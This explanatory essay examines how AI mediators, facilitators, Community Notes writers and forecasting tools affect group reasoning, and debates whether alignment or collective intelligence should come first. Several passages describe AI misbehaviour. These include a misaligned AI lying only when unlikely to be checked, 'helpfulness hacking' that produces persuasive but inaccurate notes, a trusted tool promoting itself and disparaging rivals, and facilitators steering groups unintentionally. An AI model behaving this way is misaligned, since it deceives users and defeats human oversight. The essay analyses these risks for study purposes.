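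In 75 other groups, one participant acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

Tessler and colleagues also measured each group's agreement by subtracting the share of members on one side from the share on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the figure by 40 points, so the average increase equals roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. But members seemed to converge just as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the increase than the AI does. The AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

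These experiments measured whether participants agreed with a statement, not whether it was true. The machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may unanimously endorse a false statement. It might help the flooding city's districts agree on how to share the cost of a barrier, but it wouldn't correct a councillor who thinks a "hundred-year flood" comes once a century.

Some critics don't want agreement to be the goal at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not argue for structuring deliberation towards consensus. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses a measure from political science that rewards consistent reasoning instead. For each pair of people, it takes one correlation for how similarly they rate the relevant considerations and another for how similarly they rank the options.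 The gap between the two correlations gives the score:

Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose two residents have a correlation of −0.6 on the considerations and −0.5 on the flood defences. The gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.8, even though they mostly disagree, because their different choices fit their different reasons. Two residents with correlations of 0.8 and −0.2 would score −1. They share their reasons but rank the options differently, so at least one of them probably hasn't connected their ranking to their reasons.

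Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions in which all five participants were AI agents. The agents were as respectful as people and as good at giving reasons, but their views were only about a third as varied as those in human assemblies, and their scores on the index improved little. This is good evidence against replacing citizens with AI agents, but weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, which starts from opinions that people wrote and lets people vote on the result.

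### Steering a group by accident

Newer experiments have put AI into live discussions. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people divide a real donation budget of $7,200 between charities. They talked in groups of three for five minutes at a time, and in most rounds an AI facilitator summarised the discussion or asked questions. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups already agreed so closely that they had little room to improve.

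Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. As with flattery, people's ratings did not accurately reflect what the AI had done for them.

The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities some differences will appear by chance, although this one was highly statistically significant. After reading the transcripts, they suggest that facilitators often made an unusual proposal seem more established than it was by repeating it in their summaries. If so, an AI can steer a group without any aim of its own, and the members would notice only by comparing their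 decision with those of other groups.

Small biases may matter more when AI handles more of the conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through a biased AI and finds that the bias grows as their opinions form. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a few AI agents helped a group settle on shared expressions, but groups with many agents settled on vaguer, less informative ones. An outsider could mistake either result for ordinary consensus.

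Group size creates another difficulty, since nobody can easily tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions is fair. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), calls this a scalable oversight problem. It proposes dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those hundred statements into ten, and then combine the ten into one. Residents could check each of the 111 statements against just ten inputs. However, points can get lost at every level. If each summary kept 90% of the points that mattered, only 73% would survive all three levels.

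### AI-written notes on social media

The largest real use of AI in group reasoning is probably Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users propose short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, but only people can rate notes.

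Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper that argued for this division of labour, give the formula at the core of the scoring system. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generously a particular user rates, and f_u × f_n is how well the note suits that user's viewpoint. The remainder, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one political camp, μ is 0.5, and all users are equally generous. A note that gets 1 from everyone in the larger camp and 0 from everyone else averages 0.7, but viewpoint fully explains why each camp's rating differs from μ, so the note scores 0. A note that gets 0.6 from both camps has a lower average but scores 0.1, so it ranks higher.

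*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that runs X, reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. It used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that early raters dislike. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People still contribute a good deal, and 30% of posts with a publicly shown note had no AI proposal.

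These are the company's own figures, but two university researchers, Li and Bakker (2026), ran a field test, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Both had helped write the 2025 proposal with X's staff. Their AI wrote 1,614 notes. Politically central raters scored them about ten percentage points higher than human notes, and right-leaning raters also scored them higher, but by a smaller margin. X still showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. One reason is that X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes often came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better.

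People can also improve an AI's draft. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI revised after users commented on them. The comments made the notes more helpful, especially comments that challenged the main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The number of people willing to judge notes grows slowly, even though AI can write almost any number of them.

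All three studies measured whether raters liked the notes, and raters may like a note that is wrong. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained on ratings learns to write neutral-sounding, well-sourced notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes were written by people, not an AI. The rating system is still a good example of getting help from an AI without trusting it, provided that enough raters open the sources. Professional fact-checkers could check the accuracy of a random sample of AI notes.

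### Five tools and what people would have to trust

Forethought, an organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, imagines further tools in *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*. Five of them concern what a society believes. Suppose the flooding city had all five, and a councillor announced that experts agree the low wall will hold.

*Provenance tracing* would show where a claim came from, which might be a newspaper article that misquoted a press release about an engineering report. The AI has to find the right documents and connect them correctly, and anyone can open them and expose a false connection. A missing document, such as a later correction, is harder to notice, but a rival tool could search for omissions, and people could easily check what it found.

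*Track records* would show how often the councillor and the experts had been right before. The AI would have to decide which past statements count as predictions and whether they came true. A reader could check any single entry, but the overall score could mislead if the AI left out predictions that failed. Vague predictions are harder to score, because people may never agree on whether "flooding will become a serious concern" came true.

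Forethought's "community notes for everything" would extend X's Community Notes to whatever people read online. An AI would describe sources fairly and choose which claims deserve a note. Readers could check the descriptions, but they would have to compare many notes to notice if the AI challenged supporters of the wall more often than opponents.

*Rhetoric highlighting* would mark "experts agree" as persuasive wording that might mislead. The reader can see the words and ignore a silly warning, so trusting the AI carries little risk in any one case. But often no fact settles whether a phrase is misleading. Researchers can at least test the tool for bias by attributing the same sentence to different speakers, as Loi did with political arguments.

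*Epistemic virtue tests* would compare AI systems on qualities such as honesty, which would also put pressure on their developers. People would have to trust whoever chose the questions and graded the answers, and trust that the AI behaves the same when nobody is testing it. They can check its confidence against known outcomes, and test for flattery by comparing the answers it gives a mayor with those it gives her opponent. But they have no answer key for judging whether it explained a moral dispute fairly.

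An untrusted AI is therefore most useful when it points to something people can examine themselves. One reader of Forethought's article thought most of the work of collective epistemics is of this kind: following up sources, tracing evidence and gathering the best arguments on each side. AI could make that work easy. But better tools won't help people who don't want to use them, and the same reader suspected that motivation is the larger problem, because people who feel threatened often say and believe whatever keeps them in good standing with their allies.

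### Why building the tools may be the easy part

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI does most of the work of building tools for group reasoning. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was the quality of the models. Forethought thinks current models are good enough for many useful tools, and that the main obstacle is now the work needed to build them. As AI takes over research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly, and the hard part will be knowing which tools to trust.

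One of the two risks that most worry Forethought is *epistemic misalignment*, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth and nobody can tell. Developers can improve a coding assistant by running its code, but they have no comparable test for whether a new way of framing a question clarifies it or merely feels satisfying. If they train the tool on what people find helpful, it may learn to persuade rather than clarify. They could ask another AI to judge, but they would need a reason to trust that AI's judgment.

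The other risk is *trust lock-in*. People adopt tools they trust, and tools gain trust because many people have adopted them. A mediocre tool that arrives early could keep its position by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Automation may make this worse for tools that identify misinformation. Building one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of, but automation would replace these with computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

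Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can audit. It also suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives evaluate other people's tools and publish the results, which costs less than building their own. But it doesn't advise waiting for a perfect tool. Some tool will come first anyway, and if people who worry about trust lock-in hold back, somebody less careful will build it.

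Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* adds that good or bad reasoning early on tends to reinforce itself. People who reason well can recognise and choose tools that help them reason better, while those who reason badly are more likely to choose tools that mislead them and, like members of a cult, to distrust anyone who points this out. AI adds another feedback loop because models learn from text that earlier models wrote.

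Societies have recovered from bad periods before. Spreading falsehoods took human effort and willing helpers, and people adapted to each new way of deceiving them. Forethought expects both safeguards to weaken because AI can do the helpers' work and can change what people read faster than institutions can respond. It thinks there is a decent chance that public reasoning will become either much better or much worse than it has ever been.

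That is possible, but Forethought's historical evidence doesn't show that the starting point determines the outcome. One of its examples is the Scientific Revolution, which must have begun when standards of evidence were lower than they later became. Forethought also notes that some tools favour honest people even in bad conditions, because provenance is hard to fake. Early choices probably matter, but a society that begins badly may still recover.

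### A way into the circle

These arguments seem to lead to a vicious circle, in which people need good judgement to pick trustworthy tools but need trustworthy tools to acquire good judgement. If that were strictly true, a society that lacked both could never acquire either, and it could use AI to improve its collective intelligence only if someone else aligned the AI first.

But people don't need good judgement in general to check a particular answer. For example, the council can ask an AI for the probability that the river will pass a certain mark next week, wait a week, and score the answer with the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the river passes the mark and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Exaggerating worsens the average score. If the true chance is 70%, an AI that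 says 70% will average 0.21, while one that says 90% will average 0.25. The councillors can compare two forecasters this way without understanding how either works.

The councillors can also find out whether the AI improves their own forecasts. Each councillor writes down a probability, looks at the AI's, and then writes down a second one. After a few hundred questions, the scores will show whether the second forecasts were better. The council should also score the average of its members' forecasts, because each member could improve while the group gets worse, as happened when the residents all copied one adviser.

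Forethought expects forecasting tools to improve with little risk of epistemic misalignment, because forecasts can be checked against what happens, at least for short-range questions. But a forecast that everybody trusts can affect what happens. If an AI predicts that a district will flood, and residents leave as a result, the city may stop maintaining the drains there, which makes a flood more likely.

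Success on small tasks helps with larger ones only if errors shrink along the way. Suppose people use each tool to help them check the next one. Let e be the share of a tool's answers that are wrong without anyone noticing, f the share of unnoticed errors that would get through even with a perfect checking tool, and m how strongly the old tool's errors carry over. Then

e for the next tool = f + m × e for the old tool

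If m is less than 1, the error rate settles at f / (1 − m). With f = 1% and m = 0.5, a first tool that is wrong 20% of the time leads to tools with error rates of 11%, then 6.5%, and eventually about 2%. With m = 0.9 the rate settles at 10%, and with m = 1.1 it grows with every new tool. These numbers are invented, but they show that the circle becomes vicious when m reaches 1, the same threshold as in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in. Checking a tool against river levels or original documents, which don't share the old tool's mistakes, lowers m, but checking it against a copy of the old tool doesn't.

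### When the AI has to be aligned

The calculation assumes that errors are accidental. A misaligned AI could deliberately mislead people by answering honestly when they are likely to check and lying when it matters most. Random checks help against habitual lying. If people thoroughly check 5% of an AI's answers, and it can't predict which, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 lies. But they have only a 5% chance of catching a single lie about whether to build the wall, so for a decision that large they need to check everything the conclusion depends on.

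Some work is hard to check at all. A mediator decides which points belong in a summary, and an AI that helps people clarify a moral question affects what they will later count as a good answer. Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. A mistake about this could be enormous, and later observations might never reveal it. For questions like these, people need an AI that is really trying to help them find the truth. Even such an AI isn't enough if it is bad at philosophy, which was Dai's worry.

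People can start using AI to improve collective intelligence before anyone has solved alignment, but they probably can't hand the hardest parts over to it. They can already use the Habermas Machine and AI-written notes, as long as people vote on the statements and read the sources. How far they can get before alignment is solved depends on how much of good group reasoning consists of tasks that somebody can check.

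### Better tools for colluders

Even a perfectly honest AI tool can help a group harm others. The owners of the ten fishing boats needed to agree on a quota and detect anyone who broke it. An AI mediator could propose shares that every owner would accept, and a monitoring tool could compare each boat's reported catch with its landings. The port's three fish buyers could use the same tools to agree on a low price and find out who was secretly paying more. Cartels often break down because their members cheat, so a tool that detects cheating may help the buyers more than the boat owners.

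Online rating systems have a similar weakness. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes, and a group with good coordination tools could manipulate it more effectively. Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools for finding the truth could use them to gain money or political power, then use that money or power to stay ahead.

Intent alignment doesn't solve this, because an AI that does what its operators want will help the buyers as readily as the fishers. An AI aligned with human values more broadly should treat the two groups differently, but it would need to know whom each agreement harms. The fishers' quota also limits supply and raises prices for customers, at least until the stock recovers. Somebody has to weigh that cost against saving the fish, and customers can take part only if they know about the agreement. The fishers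 might be willing to publish theirs, but the buyers would want a mediator that keeps everything private, as the Habermas Machine does with its members' opinions.

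## Which problem to work on first

Building reasoning tools takes money, computing power and skilled people, many of whom could work on alignment instead. Some writers favor aligning AI first and then having it improve human reasoning. Others would stop developing stronger AI and use the time to improve people or their institutions. Still others would build reasoning tools with today's AI while alignment research continues.

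### Aligning AI first

Putting alignment first follows from Christiano's ranking of the narrow problem above the wider ones, and from Shah's hope that a correctable AI would help people reflect. People can return to questions they neglected as long as they keep control of their AI. But alignment has to succeed early enough to leave time for reflection before anyone uses AI to make irreversible decisions.

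Many people who favour this order hope that weaker AI systems will do the research needed to align stronger ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, expects this to work in many possible futures but by no means all. AI would have to improve slowly enough, and developers would have to coordinate well enough, for researchers to fix problems as they arose. The essay suggests that researchers will probably end up unsure whether their methods work. Somebody would then have to gamble on releasing a superhuman AI or stop others from releasing one. That decision would require good collective judgement, which society wouldn't yet have started to improve under this plan.

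### Halting AI and making people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want to shut down the companies developing it. They would use the time to make humans smarter, for reasons given in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people aren't yet good at telling a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who consistently overestimated how close they were to making gold, and think a similar mistake about superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

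A halt alone would therefore not be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that ordinary researchers, even with a hundred years to work, would choose a plausible non-solution and kill everyone. He and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein, who would notice when they were rationalising. They prefer enhancing people to asking a smarter AI, because enhanced people would have much the same brains and social motives as everyone else. An AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, they argue, and nobody could check its answer. They are very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice. They also accept that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, and would guard against this by choosing visibly altruistic people and raising their intelligence slowly.

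*HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) envisions gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, most likely through reprogenetics, which means influencing the genes of future children. Some parents already do this when they screen embryos for disease risk. A child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development anyway, because even people already enhanced well past Einstein's level might need years or decades to solve alignment, and they probably couldn't do it quickly under the pressure of an arms race. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone whose company works on gene editing for embryos and adults reports slow but significant progress. This person still thinks that people working now are the most likely to solve alignment, but wants a plan ready in case AI development is paused.

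Whether smarter people would make AI safer is disputed. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) offers a quick argument, called the reversal test, that more intelligence would probably help. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. The first premise is doubtful, since a less intelligent species might never build superintelligent AI. A better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. If the first superintelligent AI has to be right, people can't learn by trial and error, so the ability to think ahead is especially valuable.

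The second part of the series collects reasons why enhancement might backfire, though its author doesn't believe all of them. Greater intelligence speeds up work that is limited by difficult ideas, such as research into new kinds of AI. Regulation is more often limited by time, because officials have to explain a danger, understand it and negotiate over it. So a smarter generation might discover new ways to build AI faster than governments could respond. Such exploratory research needs few chips, which makes it harder to regulate than large training runs.

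Smarter individuals may not form a wiser group. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, intelligent pairs did better on problems with one right answer. But ten brilliant boat owners who share a fishery would still have an incentive to overfish. They might devise a quota sooner, but also find better ways to evade it. Douglas's plan for societal uplift focuses on institutions instead, and would also delay dangerous AI until people could build it safely.

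Both plans depend on holding back AI, which would require rival companies and governments to cooperate, perhaps for decades. A world that managed this would already be much better at acting together than ours. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by pointing out that people can support a halt while disagreeing about enhancement. That makes a coalition easier to form, but the coalition would still have to enforce the halt.

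### Building reasoning tools now

In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden argues for working on AI tools for reasoning now. Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power, so he expects most of the danger to come from people who underestimate the risk. Good advice that they trusted could prevent that mistake. He isn't sure whether AI will learn to give such advice before or after it acquires the abilities that make the advice necessary, and he wants the advice to come sooner. Making models more capable in general would also bring the danger sooner, so he prefers work that gets more use out of abilities models already have.

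His other reasons for starting early concern trust. An organisation that begins now will have a track record by the time people need it. In many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI's answers will favour, and people may find it easier to agree on a method before they see its results. The flooding city's districts could test several forecasting models on past floods and agree to rely on the best one. If they waited until a model had rated one district unsafe, homeowners there would have a strong reason to call it unreliable.

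This order assumes that people can get useful help from an AI they don't fully trust. That seems right for tasks somebody can check. But a head start helps bad tools as well as good ones, and work on tools may take people away from alignment. Finnveden concedes that one of the best arguments against working on many of these questions now is that AI can help solve them later.

### Which questions can wait

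*Which questions can't we punt?* (Forethought, 2026) argues for postponing, by default, questions about AI strategy that nobody needs answered until AI can do much more of the research. There are already more questions about AI strategy than people have time to study, and AI should eventually provide far more research capacity, so work done now on questions that can wait will add little. Forethought's rough guess is that capacity will reach a hundred times today's level in about five years, though it might take anywhere from one and a half to fifteen. In case that forecast is wrong, Forethought would make a brief first attempt at each question before postponing it.

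Alignment and collective intelligence each include work that can wait and work that can't, so the rule doesn't put either one first. Forethought would postpone most plans for aligning superintelligent AI, but would study now how to make earlier systems safe enough to trust with difficult research. In collective intelligence, it would postpone designing laws for coexistence with superintelligent agents, but treats two questions as urgent: how to protect people's ability to make sense of the world, and which checks on power will stop working as AI spreads.

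In the comments, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, calculated how much difference this should make. Let V be the value of some present work if AI never does that work later. Let p be the chance that AI does at least a hundred times as much work on the same question before anyone needs the answer. If that happens, the present work keeps at most about a hundredth of its value:

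expected value = (1 − p) × V + p × V / 100

The result is 0.505V, or about half of V, when p = 50%, and 0.109V, or about a tenth, when p = 90%. Halving a project's value may not be a reason to drop it, because the best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another. Ord concluded that whether a question can wait is one important factor in choosing what to work on, but shouldn't rule anything out by itself.

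He then asked how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. An extra hour on a topic is then worth an amount proportional to

(1 − p) / (hours already spent)

The best division of hours makes one more hour equally valuable on every topic, since otherwise moving an hour from one topic to another would help. So among equally important topics, the hours spent on each should be proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance that the work becomes redundant. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two equally important questions, one of which can't wait. If the other has a 50% chance of becoming redundant, it should get half as many people, or about 33 against 67. At 90%, it should get a tenth as many, or about 9 against 91. Even nine people would do more than a small first attempt. Ord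 noted that his calculation only covers cases where help is either overwhelming or absent.

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought accepted the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about the problem. Early work on a late question matters mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time, so he would ask what people can achieve in those worlds. Those worlds probably go worse overall, but people may have more or less influence over them. If there is a 50% chance of no help, and a project would be three times as valuable as usual in that case, its expected value is about one and a half times the usual figure and postponing it would be a mistake. If the project would be only a fifth as valuable, its expected value falls to about a tenth of the usual figure.

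People may also be able to make timely AI help more likely. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of going well with AI help and a 30% chance without it, and the chance of getting that help is 50%. Raising the chance of getting help to 60% would raise the overall chance of a good future by three percentage points. To achieve as much through direct work that makes a difference only if AI help doesn't arrive, researchers would have to raise the 30% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Cotton-Barratt thinks it matters so much to get useful AI advice sooner. Ord agreed that this could be important.

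Cotton-Barratt and Ord continued to disagree about how high p can reasonably go. Cotton-Barratt thought it could exceed 90%. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution, who could have safely predicted that much more thinking about space would happen before anyone reached the moon. Ord thought p could be that high for only a few questions, because outsiders might not get access to the best AI, people might need an answer early so that others had time to accept it, and AI might improve at engineering well before philosophy.

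Some work is also valuable for what it teaches the people who do it. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, someone with scenario planning experience said the main value of such planning often comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. A council that left this planning to an AI might get a better document but would miss the discussion. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* asks which questions people can safely leave to AI and which they should answer themselves. If people partly create their values by reflecting on them, they should answer at least some questions about values themselves.

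### How fast AI is improving

How long people can postpone work on either problem depends on how fast AI improves, and measurements of that speed disagree. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. UK AISI later estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. But METR says its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that limit, so its chart can no longer show whether the trend is continuing.

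Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once and then continued at a steady, fast pace. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, sees no clear rise in how well OpenAI's models do on real research tasks.

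Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He thinks METR's figures may keep rising partly because companies use more computing power on each task, which doesn't show up in a test that ignores cost. He adds that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works best on skills where a computer can check the answer, so scores on those skills are a poor guide to other skills. One common mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is treating AI research as just programming.

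In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone who takes this seriously shouldn't base all their plans on one date.

### What more research capacity can't speed up

Postponing work makes sense for questions that people can answer by thinking. A commenter on Forethought's argument pointed out that other preparations have built-in delays, such as setting up systems to detect new diseases or building a coalition around an idea. Institutional reform often has such delays too. AI could draft a new law in a minute, but legislators would still have to debate it, officials would have to learn to apply it, and courts would have to settle what it meant.

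In another online discussion, a commenter doubted that large institutions could change in less than about three years, even with AI's help. If AI went from being able to improve institutions to threatening human survival faster than that, institutional reform wouldn't be a workable path to safety. Over three years, the length of task AI can do will grow about 500-fold if it doubles every four months, or about 35-fold if it doubles every seven, so a rule written for the AI of the first year might make little sense by the third.

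This objection is a serious one to waiting for better AI before improving institutions, but a weaker one to starting now. If a reform takes three years and people will have only two after powerful AI arrives, they need to start at least a year before then, using the AI they already have. They can also choose reforms that don't depend on particular models, such as a rule about who may stop a training run.

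Research may not be enough even for the problems that are mostly philosophical. One essayist lists several that would remain after AI is aligned, including the welfare of AI systems, gradual disempowerment and moral error, and expects research agendas to solve none of them within ten years. A good future may require solutions to all of them. If there were five such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says he thinks people probably can't reduce every risk of this kind to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. He worries that a movement to solve these problems will become overconfident if it doesn't say this early.

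The essayist considers other routes: finding research that would help with every problem at once, pausing AI, building human-level AI and pausing there, or training AI to be good at philosophy. The essayist thinks a pause is the best of these, but doubts that people could achieve one or would use the time well. A reader replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can, and that superintelligent AI would be better at philosophy than people almost by definition. Even if so, somebody still has to act on the answers. The essayist's example is factory farming, which continues although most moral philosophers think it is wrong.

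### Two problems with one deadline

Each of the three orders requires some progress on the problem it leaves for later. Aligning AI first requires developers and governments that can wait, a halt requires unusually good cooperation before anyone has improved cooperation, and starting with reasoning tools requires tools reliable enough for people to use safely. These dependencies make alignment and collective intelligence hard to schedule separately, though they don't make them the same problem.

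Suppose the flooding city needs a trustworthy adviser, which will take engineers six years to build, and a council that can act on good advice, which will take eight. The two jobs have different tests of success. If the next flood is fifteen years away, the city can finish either job before starting the other. If it is ten years away, the city has to do both at once. If it is five years away, neither will be ready unless unfinished work on one can help the other. For example, an early version of the adviser might point out the weakest stretch of the old wall, and a partly reformed council might repair it.

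People can delay powerful AI if their institutions are good enough to agree on a delay and enforce it, so progress on collective intelligence can give alignment researchers more time. Progress on alignment can make reasoning tools more trustworthy while people are still deciding whether to delay. Anyone who decides to finish one problem first has to explain how to solve it without help from the other.
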